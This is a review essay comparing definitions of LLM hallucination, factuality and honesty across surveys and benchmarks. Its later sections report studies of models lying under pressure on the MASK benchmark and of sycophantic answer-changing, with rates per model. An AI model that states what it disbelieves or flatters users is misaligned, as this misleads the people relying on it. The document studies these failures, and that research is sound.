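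Papers in 2026 still defined "extrinsic" differently, so a rate of extrinsic hallucination is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows *HalluLens* but measures hallucination against the knowledge a model can be expected to have seen in training. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) attributes a category of "unverifiable fabrications" to Ji and colleagues, although Ji's survey allowed extrinsic statements to be true. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "extrinsic" to describe the cause of a hallucination, which can be "knowledge-driven" (extrinsic) or "model-driven" (intrinsic). It credits this usage to Huang and colleagues, who use neither term that way.

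### True statements without support

If the training data are the reference, a true statement can be a hallucination even when no document is involved. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey that defines its terms mathematically, calls this a "procedural hallucination". It defines a hallucination as any response to a query *q* that falls outside *F(q)*, the set of acceptable responses. A factual hallucination contains at least one statement outside *D*, the set of all true statements about the world. In a procedural hallucination, every statement belongs to *D*, but no item in *X*, the factual knowledge in the training data, supports any of them.

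The model in such a case is right by luck, and Li and colleagues reasonably argue that this makes it unreliable even when its answers are correct. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Kalai's birthday correctly on a fourth attempt, that answer would have had no more basis than the three wrong ones. A definition based only on whether the output matches the world does not distinguish such a guess from knowledge.

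However, the formula does not quite match the idea. A response counts as a procedural hallucination only if *all* its statements lack support, so a response with one well-known fact and nine lucky guesses does not count. Each statement also needs support from a single training item, so a sound conclusion that follows only from two documents together has no support. An accurate summary of this morning's news from a retrieved article also counts as a procedural hallucination, because the news is not in the model's training data.

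Li and colleagues also describe the training data inconsistently. Their definition makes *X* a subset of *D*, which would mean everything the model learned is true, but their account of causes divides *X* into correct and incorrect parts and attributes some hallucinations to the incorrect part. Their category of procedural hallucination conflicts with their general definition too, since an answer that is correct by luck can belong to *F(q)*.

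### "Edison invented the light bulb"

Huang and colleagues use the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb as an example twice. They classify it as a relation error in their taxonomy, because Edison improved earlier designs. When they discuss causes, they call it an "imitative falsehood", a mistake the model copies from training data in which it appears often. The labels are compatible because the first describes the error and the second describes its origin.

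The second example is also flawed, because the question is who "is credited with" the invention. The model answers Edison, which is true because many people do credit him. The plain claim that Edison invented the light bulb would be a better test, provided that the user supplies no document and the training data often repeat the claim.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) defines a hallucination as a claim that the model's training data do not support. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a claim that conflicts with established world knowledge or lacks support in the supplied context. It also labels each hallucination by its relation to the training data. In Type A, the correct fact was in the data. In Type B, the data contained an incorrect fact, or a fact that the model took out of context. In Type C, the data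 contained none of these.

| Definition | Reference when there is no document | Verdict on the Edison claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | World knowledge | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Zhang and colleagues | World knowledge | Fact-conflicting hallucination |
| Huang and colleagues | Real-world facts | Factuality hallucination (relation error) |
| Bang and colleagues | Training data | Not a hallucination, but a factual error |
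| Cossio, abstract | Training data or reality | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Cossio, main text | Training data for "extrinsic", the world for "factuality" | Factuality hallucination, but not extrinsic |
| Li and colleagues | The set of true statements | Factual hallucination |
| *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* | Training data | Not a hallucination |
| Ravichander and colleagues | World knowledge | Hallucination of Type B, and probably also Type A |

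The last row probably gets both labels because a large collection of web text will also contain accurate histories of the light bulb. Ravichander and colleagues allow for such cases, giving the example of a collection that contains both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya.

Under some definitions, supplying a document can change whether an answer counts as a hallucination. If the user provides an accurate history of the light bulb and the model still names Edison as the inventor, Bang and colleagues would call the answer an intrinsic hallucination. If the document itself names Edison, the answer is faithful to it and counts as an error only under definitions that compare answers with real-world facts.

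### Objections to using the training data

Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot apply the definition directly. Ravichander and colleagues traced software packages invented by eight models, but only OLMo's training data was public. For the Llama and GPT models, they had to search public web collections that may differ from the real training data.

Bang and colleagues respond by using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, since most advanced models have presumably trained on it, and by asking about things that do not exist. But Wikipedia is a very small part of a model's training data. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, estimates its size at about 6.3 billion tokens, whereas small open models train on roughly 2 to 15 trillion. An answer that disagrees with Wikipedia may be well supported elsewhere in the training data.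 If a test question about the light bulb came from a Wikipedia page that credits earlier inventors, the answer "Edison" would count as a hallucination, even though the definition implies that it is not one.

Wikipedia is also a common stand-in for world knowledge, so researchers using rival definitions often check answers against the same text. Bang and colleagues found that models ranked similarly on their short-answer test and on SimpleQA, a factuality benchmark.

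The objection is weaker when researchers do the training themselves. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* studies differential privacy, a way of training that limits what a model can reveal about any single record. Its definition of hallucination separates claims unsupported by the fine-tuning data from claims unsupported by the pre-training data, so a fact the model learned in pre-training can still be a fine-tuning hallucination. This distinction is useful in an experiment about what a model learns from new text, but it would be much less useful to someone who buys access to a finished model.

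Even open data would not reveal what a model has learned. Brunello notes that researchers cannot precisely map a model's internal knowledge and can only ask it questions and check the answers. Ravichander and colleagues searched data for facts in the form the model stated them, and acknowledge that a collection may only imply a fact, which such a search could miss.

A second objection is that training data contradict themselves. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the data supports it, and they treat controversial statements the same way. This rule is consistent but very permissive, because a trillion words of web text will contain some support for almost any popular falsehood, including the one about Obama's birthplace.

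The invented software packages are a harder case. When Ravichander and colleagues searched OLMo's training data, they found 28 of the 73 package names that OLMo had made up. They also found 21 of Llama-3-70B's 29 invented names in a public collection. Some of the names belonged to modules inside private projects, and others to packages that developers had since abandoned. On a literal reading of the rule, these names would not be hallucinations, even though a programmer who tried to install the packages would fail. Bang and colleagues could answer that a name in a private project does not support the claim that a public package exists. That is reasonable, but then someone has to judge what the training data support, and the definition loses much of the simplicity that was supposed to be its advantage.

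The third objection is that users care whether an answer is true, not where the model got it. The answers "Tokyo" and "Cape Town" both misinform someone who asks where the latest Olympics were held. Bang and colleagues do not deny this, and they want developers to measure factuality too, but with separate benchmarks.

Their argument about remedies is partly persuasive here. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes "stubborn" hallucinations, in which a model gives the same wrong answer with high confidence every time. These errors look statistically like knowledge, so methods that check for disagreement among repeated answers miss them. A falsehood repeated often in the training data, such as the Edison claim, may well produce this kind of error. In that case, training a model to abstain when its confidence is low would do little good.

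But this is a reason to record where an error came from, not necessarily to stop calling it a hallucination. *HALoGEN* labels errors by origin and still uses truth as the test for questions without a document. That seems better for most purposes, since it gives developers the distinction they need without telling users that a false answer was not a hallucination.

Using the world as the reference is also difficult because people disagree about the facts. Brunello notes that people dispute even the Moon landings, though he treats this as an extreme case. Ravichander and colleagues concede that sources can conflict and that established knowledge has no single definition, so they choose one source of truth for each task. A different choice could produce different labels.

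### Proposals for a single definition

Several recent papers propose making the choice of reference part of the definition. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) begins with a user who supplies the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true.

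Their definition has three parts that a researcher must specify:

- The reference world contains the possible states of affairs, the history of the interaction and the rules that connect them. It can be a document, a database or a computer simulation.
- The view function determines which part of that world the model can see.
- The conflict policy determines which source wins when sources disagree.

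Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

The framework handles the Olympics examples well. "Tokyo" is true if the reference world is an encyclopedia from September 2023 and false if it is the December 2024 edition. In the Mars example, "Paris" is false under a policy that puts the supplied document above general knowledge. The framework identifies the choice that divides Bang and colleagues from the surveys they criticize, but it does not settle which side is right.

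Liu and colleagues also say that their definition subsumes the earlier ones, which is doubtful. If the source is the reference world, an extrinsic statement in the 2022 sense is unknown, not false, so their definition would not count it as a hallucination. A researcher could avoid this by declaring the source complete and treating anything missing from it as false. But then a true addition would count as false, which is a strange way to describe it.

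They also exclude errors of incentive, in which a model can detect its own uncertainty but answers confidently because its training rewarded confidence. Their formula cannot exclude these errors because it uses only the claims in the output. It counts DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays as hallucinations whether the model was mistaken or guessing.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* offers a "unified and probabilistic" alternative. A checking procedure estimates the probability that a response agrees with the input, with external knowledge or with both, and the response is a hallucination if the probability falls below a threshold ε. The formula doesn't specify which reference to use or what to do when the two conflict, as they do in the Mars example. The label also depends on the quality of the checker, because a poor one could give a true answer a low probability.

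Liu and colleagues' framework works best where a computer can store the entire reference world. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds tests from small grid-based games, chess positions and records of work on a Linux computer. In some of the games, a notice board contradicts what the model has already observed, and the stated policy is that observation takes priority over the board. The program tracks the true state of each game, so no person has to label the answers.

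OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of the grid questions about things directly in view, but on 25.3% of those that required it to work out causes or predict the effects of an action. Liu and colleagues count both kinds of error as hallucinations, though many researchers would call a failed prediction a reasoning error. The method is also hard to extend to ordinary questions because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier paper, open questions have no complete reference world. They recommend checking answers, such as a model's answer about Edison, against a limited and dated source, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia.

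## Factuality surveys and parametric knowledge

Factuality surveys examine which facts a model has and whether it can use them, whereas hallucination surveys classify errors. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of how models store and use information, traces this question to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. That 2019 paper tested which facts BERT and similar models could supply without looking anything up or further training, and concluded that such models might supplement or even replace conventional databases of facts.

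### What the surveys mean by factuality

Cunxiang Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, define factuality as a model's ability to generate content that follows factual information, including common sense, world knowledge and facts from specialist fields such as medicine and law. They consider only clear and undisputed facts, and judge content against reliable sources such as dictionaries, Wikipedia or textbooks.

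Their abstract defines the "factuality issue" differently, as the probability that a model produces content inconsistent with established facts. The two definitions give different results for a model that always answers "I don't know". It never produces false content, so it has no factuality issue by the abstract's definition, but it also lacks the capability to state facts.

Yuxia Wang, Minghan Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Factuality of Large Language Models*, adopt nearly the same definition and try to distinguish factuality from hallucination. They attribute factual errors to a model's failure to learn or use knowledge, and describe a hallucination as content that has no basis in the given source but may still be true. They drop this distinction for models that process images, where they define "factuality or hallucination" as a single phenomenon, a response that is inconsistent with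 the image. By their earlier account this is hallucination, because the image is a supplied source.

*Factuality challenges in the era of large language models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) discusses the effects of false information on the public. The team includes professional fact-checkers. Their October 2023 preprint does not formally define factuality. It calls factually false statements hallucinations, then divides hallucinations into problems of "faithfulness" to the input and of "factualness" with respect to world knowledge. Huang and colleagues published almost the same division a month later.

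Bang and colleagues want to keep hallucination and factuality separate, and cite both Cunxiang Wang's survey and the published article by Augenstein and colleagues in support. The article's abstract does not help their case, since it describes false, erroneous or misleading content as "commonly referred to as hallucinations". A table from the article, which Augenstein (2024) showed in the talk *Detecting Factual Errors of Large Language Models*, uses the word more narrowly. It lists hallucinations under "grounding deficiency", one of several factuality challenges.

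Some of the challenges in the preprint can arise without a false statement. One is "undersourcing." Nearly half the sentences produced by AI search engines had no citation, and about a quarter of the sentences with citations cited sources that did not support the claim. Another is that conversations with chatbots are private, so fact-checkers cannot see a false claim spreading. Augenstein and colleagues also cover deliberate misuse. If someone asks for a fake news story and the model writes one, the output is false but is what the user wanted.

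### How models store, recall and update facts

Cunxiang Wang and colleagues review evidence that models store much of their factual knowledge in feed-forward layers, the parts of a network that process each token separately. In one account, such a layer treats its input as a query and compares it with a set of stored keys, each paired with a value. The layer's output is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each key matches the query. Researchers have found that the values often correspond to concepts a person can recognize. But most of this work examines single facts, and it is still unclear how a model organizes and connects them.

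A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. In one of the survey's examples, a model correctly names Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it answers that there is no widely known information. ChatGPT likewise fails some questions taken from Wikipedia, although its training data included Wikipedia.

The studies in the survey differ on how much models know. In one, background documents written by InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, contained the right answer more often than the top documents found by a search. In another, models' accuracy on a question depended heavily on how many training documents mentioned its topic. These findings are compatible if models know common facts well and rare ones badly.

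*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measures how well models recall scholarly references and finds that the quality of recall follows an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithm of the model's size and the logarithm of the topic's frequency in the training data. At the bottom of the curve, models fabricate references from a template. At the top, further increases in size or frequency make little difference. The curve explains about 60% of the variation across 16 models, which is a good fit for two variables but leaves a lot unexplained.

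Stored facts also go out of date. Cunxiang Wang and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT was asked when Russia attacked Kyiv and replied that no attack had taken place as of its last update in September 2021. They list this as a factual error, but the reply is true as worded because it gives the cut-off date. Its fault is that it doesn't tell the user when the attack happened.

One remedy is model editing, which changes a model's weights to correct a particular fact. Researchers check that the edited model reliably gives the new answer, gives it when the question is paraphrased, and answers questions about unrelated facts as before. Augenstein and colleagues point out that these checks miss "ripple effects" on related facts. For example, if an edit gives a company a new chief executive, the model should also change its answer about who held the job before.

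The other remedy is to supplement stored knowledge with retrieval. This can fail even when the search finds a relevant page. Cunxiang Wang and colleagues describe a model that was asked the nationality of the director of *Citizen Mavzik*, a Russian-language film. The model correctly identified the director as Alan Melikdjanian. He is a Soviet-born American, but the model said he was from Russia, apparently because the retrieved page mentioned Russian several times.

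Yuxia Wang and colleagues say less about how models store facts and group the remedies by whether developers apply them in pre-training, in fine-tuning, while the model generates text, or afterwards. They also identify a more basic obstacle, that models "learn a language distribution, not facts". Training rewards a model for predicting probable text, which may be false.

### Where factuality and hallucination come apart

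Cunxiang Wang and colleagues distinguish factuality from hallucination in a table that classifies outputs as factual or non-factual and as hallucinated or not. They count "I don't know" as non-factual but not hallucinated. They classify the answer "Neil Armstrong" to the question of who landed on the Moon with Apollo 11 the same way, because it omits Buzz Aldrin. Their example of an output that is factual but hallucinated is a story about a rabbit and a dog, written for a user who asked for one about a rabbit and a wolf becoming friends.

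"Non-factual" is a misleading name for the first two answers, since neither contains a false statement. They lack information that the user wanted, though even this is not always true of "I don't know". The survey's list of benchmarks includes SelfAware, which mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, and a model does well on the latter by recognizing that they have no answer. The table would need to separate abstaining on unanswerable questions from abstaining on questions with known answers.

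The table also omits summaries that accurately repeat a source's error, such as a misprinted birthday. These are unfactual but not hallucinations in the older sense, though they would presumably count as factuality hallucinations under Huang and colleagues' definitions. Cunxiang Wang and colleagues mostly leave summarization out of their survey, partly because the source texts often contain false content.

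Cunxiang Wang and colleagues treat hallucination as one kind of factuality problem, alongside outdated information and missing specialist knowledge, while Huang and colleagues treat factuality as one of two categories of hallucination. The rabbit story doesn't fit the first classification because it is a hallucination that raises no question of fact. The second leaves out answers like "I don't know", which can reveal missing knowledge without being hallucinations.

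The distinction affects how models score. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and on the other 40 the first gives false answers while the second abstains. They show the same amount of knowledge, but only the first hallucinates. A third model that answers 40 correctly and abstains on 60 shows less knowledge than either and does not hallucinate.

### How much the benchmark lists share

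If the two groups of surveys cover different things, their main benchmark lists should differ. The table compares Huang and colleagues' list with those of the two factuality surveys.

| Surveys compared | Benchmarks listed | Benchmarks in both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Cunxiang Wang and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | 14 and 17 | 4 (TruthfulQA, HaluEval, FreshQA, RealTimeQA) |
| Yuxia Wang and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | 14 and 17 | 4 (TruthfulQA, HaluEval, FreshQA, FELM) |
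| Cunxiang Wang and colleagues; Yuxia Wang and colleagues | 14 and 14 | 5 (TruthfulQA, HaluEval, FreshQA, MMLU, SelfAware) |

The three surveys' benchmark lists overlap little, and the two factuality surveys share only one more benchmark with each other than each shares with the hallucination survey. All three lists include TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite answers based on common misconceptions; FreshQA, which asks about facts that change at different speeds; and HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize hallucinated text.

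These counts understate what the surveys have in common. Huang and colleagues discuss PopQA in their text but leave it out of their table, while Cunxiang Wang and colleagues cover SelfCheckGPT and FACTOR in other tables. Including these three raises the overlap between the two surveys from four to seven.

The remaining differences partly reflect what each team wanted to test. Four of the ten benchmarks that appear only in Cunxiang Wang's list, including MMLU and C-Eval, are broad collections of tasks or exam questions. Eight of the thirteen that appear only in Huang's list test methods for detecting hallucinations. The labels can also be uncertain. Huang and colleagues mark the SelfCheckGPT dataset as a test of faithfulness in their table, but explain in their text that annotators checked it for factuality.

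Survey authors also treat one another's work as direct competition. Yuxia Wang and colleagues compare their survey with seven earlier "surveys on the factuality of LLMs", four of which are about hallucination. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, 2025), a review of fact-checking, likewise treats hallucination as one of several challenges in judging factual accuracy.

Factuality and hallucination surveys treat false answers to factual questions in much the same way, citing many of the same studies and recommending similar remedies. Factuality surveys also examine missing knowledge and how models store knowledge, so they are more useful to a researcher who wants to know why a model abstains too often. Hallucination surveys also cover departures from a document or an instruction, which makes them more useful to someone building summarizers.

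### Knowledge boundaries

Neither Wang survey gives a precise test for whether a model knows something. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) attempts one. It represents a piece of knowledge *k* by a set *Q* of question-and-answer pairs that express it in different ways. Researchers can test only some of these pairs. A model passes on a pair if it gives the right answer a probability above a threshold ε. This yields four types of knowledge:

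- Prompt-agnostic known knowledge: the model passes on every pair that researchers tested.
- Prompt-sensitive known knowledge: the model fails on at least one tested pair, but passes on some pair in *Q*.
- Model-specific unknown knowledge: people know the fact, but the model fails on every pair in *Q*.
- Model-agnostic unknown knowledge: no human knows the answer, so *Q* is empty.

Unlike the Wang surveys, this survey does not take one wrong answer as proof that a model lacks a fact. Under its scheme, the Tom Cruise example counts as prompt-sensitive knowledge, provided that both questions express the same fact. The scheme also separates several reasons for "I don't know": the model may know the fact but need a different prompt, it may lack a fact that people know, or nobody may know. The survey criticizes existing methods of teaching refusal for treating the last two cases alike, because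 a search might answer a question that one model cannot.

The survey defines the full set of knowledge as what humans know, then draws model-agnostic unknown knowledge from that set, so this fourth type is always empty if the definitions are read literally. Requiring only one correct answer is also too lenient. A model that answers yes to every question will get "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" right, and the definition doesn't exclude such questions. Researchers also can't prove that a fact is absent from a model, because they can't try every possible wording of a question.

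A weakness more relevant to hallucination is that the survey's category of model-specific unknown knowledge, to which it mainly links factuality hallucinations, combines ignorance with false belief. The correct answer has a low probability both when a model guesses a stranger's birthday and when it confidently answers that Edison invented the light bulb, but abstention training is likely to help only with the guess.

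Later work shows how much the apparent boundary of a model's knowledge depends on the test. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, suspected that strict scoring rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "JFK" when the answer key has "John F. Kennedy". They restricted models to a single accepted form of each name and tested them on 19,137 general knowledge questions. The score of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 33.0% with the restriction, slightly above the larger model's score without it. Some of the gain may come from ruling out answers that name nothing real, rather than from recovering hidden knowledge.

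Abstention is an unreliable sign too. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding an "Unknown" option can make a model abstain on problems it can solve. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Ziquan Wang and Lu (2026) automate the search for a model's knowledge boundary by training a program to generate questions on either side of it. They place a question inside the boundary if the model can answer it confidently. By that criterion alone, a confident false belief would presumably fall inside.

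*LUMOS* (2026) separates whether the training data contained a fact from whether the model states it correctly. A model can have seen a fact and still get it wrong, or give a right answer that its training data did not contain. For each of the four combinations, *LUMOS* also considers the model's confidence and consistency. A right answer that was not in the training data resembles the lucky guess that Li and colleagues call a procedural hallucination, though it could also be a sound inference from other facts.

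## Whether surveys merged honesty with factual accuracy

A model that gives a wrong answer may be mistaken, or it may be saying something it does not believe. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, drew this distinction a few months before Ji and colleagues wrote their survey. They call a system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods.

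Suppose that a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. There are four possible cases:

| | The model believes its answer | The model disbelieves its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | It believes "Canberra" and says "Canberra": honest and correct | It believes "Sydney" and says "Canberra": a lie that happens to be true |
| **The answer is false** | It believes "Sydney" and says "Sydney": an honest mistake | It believes "Canberra" and says "Sydney": an ordinary lie |

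An accuracy test compares a model's answer with an answer key, so it shows whether the answer is correct but not whether it matches what the model believes. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and changing models' internal states, makes this criticism of most truthfulness tests. It divides untruthful output into capability failures, where the model's belief is wrong, and dishonesty, where the model does not convey its belief.

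Under the usual definition of lying, a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. An accuracy test would mark that statement correct. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, instructs its automated judge to count such statements as lies and not to count false statements that the model believes.

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which suggests that it was guessing and had no belief to express or conceal. *Truthful AI* defines an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes, so stating any of those dates as fact would still be dishonest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that whether an answer is honest depends on what the question means. "Is there a date you believe to be right?" and "What is your best guess?" have different honest answers, and the paper adopts the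 best-guess reading. Many guesses would count as honest under that reading, but DeepSeek-V3's would be hard to call honest because the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

### Where the surveys put belief

The definitions by Ji and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues do not mention what the model believes, so they don't address honesty. This does not necessarily mean they confuse honesty with accuracy. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) remarks that because "hallucination" has no agreed definition, one can treat lies either as a kind of hallucination or as a separate category. It adds that hallucinations are often "honest mistakes", a claim about the model's state that none of these definitions requires.

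Siheng Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, go further and count some factual errors as dishonesty, listing "confidently presenting wrong answers" among dishonest behaviors. They report that earlier definitions of honesty range from not stating what one disbelieves to a broad definition that includes truthfulness and calibration. They draw two requirements from these definitions: self-knowledge, which means recognizing what one knows and does not know, and self-expression, which means faithfully conveying what one knows.

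Such an answer may well show a lack of self-knowledge, but it isn't necessarily dishonest in the ordinary sense. Even a perfectly calibrated model gives some confident wrong answers, and it would be strange to call those dishonest when the model's confidence matched how often it was correct.

The benchmarks in the survey have the same problem. One of them, Idk, asks a model each question several times and marks the question as known if enough answers are correct. Like *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, it treats a false belief as ignorance. A model that firmly believes Edison invented the light bulb gets credit for replying "I don't know", even though that misreports its belief. Other benchmarks treat Wikipedia questions as known to every model, although, as Siheng Li and colleagues acknowledge, models do not absorb everything in their training data.

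*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, a review by Yue Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), merges honesty with factual accuracy most clearly. It defines honesty as models' capacity to state "what they believe and what is factually accurate". Under this definition, a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia cannot honestly name any city as the capital, because "Sydney" is inaccurate and the model does not believe "Canberra".

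In their test, another language model judges whether each response acknowledges the limits of what a language model can know or do, which does not measure what the tested model believes. One response they list as dishonest, from a category of questions beyond models' expertise, names trimethylamines as the toxin behind Haff disease. The surveys of hallucination would call this a fabrication or a factual error, and the test does not show whether the model believed it. Even the best models had honesty rates below 75%, but this figure partly reflects how often they attempted questions they should have declined.

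*BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) separates the components better. Its ten scenarios are grouped under self-knowledge, non-deceptiveness and consistency. The deception scenarios include a game of Werewolf, in which the model has to conceal its role, and a test in which it can mislead a burglar into taking the cheaper of two objects. These measure willingness to deceive rather than knowledge, though the rules of Werewolf call for bluffing.

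The consistency group is harder to justify as a measure of honesty. One of its scores measures how much a model's accuracy varies when the prompt's spacing changes or "Context" becomes "CONTEXT". A model that fails this test is unreliable, but it has not necessarily misreported anything.

Even researchers who accept the distinction sometimes use accuracy as a stand-in for belief. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) separates stating what one believes from stating what is true. It then assumes that when a common model gets a general knowledge question wrong, the model has more likely made something up than learned a falsehood. This assumption is plausible for ordinary trivia, but not for the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which the paper names as an exception.

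### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they seem to want to hear. The surveys and benchmarks put this behavior in different places:

| Work | Confident false belief | Lie | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei Huang and colleagues | Factuality hallucination | Factuality hallucination, if the statement is false | A cause of hallucination |
| Siheng Li and colleagues | Dishonest, for lack of self-knowledge | Dishonest, for lack of self-expression | A failure of self-expression |
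| Yue Huang and colleagues | Not honest, because inaccurate | Not honest | Part of truthfulness, alongside hallucination and honesty |
| Chern and colleagues | Counts against self-knowledge | Deceptive | Deceptive |

In their hallucination survey, Lei Huang and colleagues attribute some hallucinations to sycophancy that arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They cite evidence that a model's internal activity encodes a belief about whether its statements are true, and say that its output sometimes contradicts that belief. In some cases the model picks a clearly incorrect answer "despite being aware of its inaccuracy". Knowingly giving a false answer is close to the standard definition of a lie, yet they list this behavior with causes such as outdated training data and gaps in rare knowledge.

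Lei Huang and colleagues use a concept of belief to explain errors but not to classify them, which is consistent with a taxonomy that does not sort errors by cause. As a result, a reader cannot tell from the label "factuality hallucination" whether the model lacked the right answer or withheld it.

Calling all sycophancy deceptive, as Chern and colleagues do, overlooks cases where the model may not be contradicting what it believes. A model that agrees with a self-described mathematician that 1 + 1 = 4 probably is. But if a user who claims to be a doctor disputes an obscure dosage, the model may reasonably treat this as evidence and change its mind. On a political question, it may have had no settled view. A test that counts changed answers does not distinguish these cases.

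Yue Huang and colleagues ran such tests on 19 models. When a user questioned an answer, QwQ-32B changed it 19% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97%. In another test, they gave each model a description of the user and measured the relative change in accuracy, which ranged from 1.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 100% for Qwen-2.5-72B. They contrast this range with hallucination tasks, where models performed more alike. The contrast suggests that sycophancy is more than a by-product of weak knowledge, though the second measure is flawed because it uses the absolute change, so a model that became more accurate would also score as sycophantic.

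### The MASK benchmark

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that measures lying and inaccuracy separately. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, argues that many honesty tests actually measure knowledge, which makes more capable models seem more honest than they are. It cites as an example Anthropic's 2023 model card, which described its honesty evaluations as checking whether models provide accurate and factual information.

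MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each is built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test then works as follows:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement about the proposition. It may, for instance, put the model in a role where the truth is inconvenient, or ask it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood.
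2. In separate neutral prompts, the researchers ask the model about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
3. Another language model converts each response into a value for the proposition, such as "above 5%". It records vague replies as having no clear value.
4. A program compares the values. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the model lied. If the belief differs from the correct answer, the model was inaccurate.

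A model that believes Sydney is the capital and says so under pressure is therefore inaccurate but not lying. A model also isn't lying if it has no consistent belief, as seems to have been the case for DeepSeek-V3 on Kalai's birthday, so MASK does not measure bluffing. The formal definition of lying also requires an intent to make someone believe the statement. Ren and colleagues build this intent into the scenarios instead of testing for it, and they exclude obvious fiction and silly requests.

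Of the 30 models tested, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of examples, compared with 44.5% for GPT-4o and 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Highly capable models tended to have accurate beliefs in over 70% of examples, so many of these lies concerned facts that the models could state correctly when they had no incentive to lie.

Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. The Spearman correlation with training computation, which is 100% when two rankings match exactly, was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning, and do not conclude that scale itself makes models dishonest.

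Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies, so a model also gets credit when it evades the question or has no consistent belief. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so they had more beliefs to contradict. The honesty score can also be much higher than the rate of explicit honesty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples.

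Ren and colleagues compared their automated labels with manual labels for 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. They also removed the pressure on GPT-4o and asked it whether its earlier response had been true. Its replies matched the automated labels in 83.6% of the cases labeled clearly honest or lying.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found less agreement when another model judged the whole conversation. That judge often found lies in responses that MASK labels honest, because a model can tell the truth about the chosen proposition and lie about something else. The paper considers this less serious when researchers use MASK for its main purpose, comparing models. MASK also leaves out lies of omission. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a broader rubric that counts true statements arranged to mislead as deception, but not ordinary mistakes.

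"Belief" here means the answer a model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a similar idea, "default belief", based on five answers from the model in its usual role as a helpful assistant. But it discards every question on which that belief is false. This makes sense for testing whether a detector can recover knowledge the model has, but it removes honest mistakes and accidentally true lies from the data. Every remaining lie is also a factual error, so an ordinary accuracy test would catch it.

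### Later scores and system cards

Models have since scored much higher on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are consistent with Ren and colleagues' view that training choices matter more than scale. If Anthropic scored the test as Ren and colleagues did, 95.4% is the share of examples without a lie, and some of those responses may have been evasive.

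Researchers have also raised honesty scores without retraining a model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B while it generated text. The model's honesty on MASK rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. The gains were largest for facts the model knew or the prompt supplied, and smaller for fabricated statistics.

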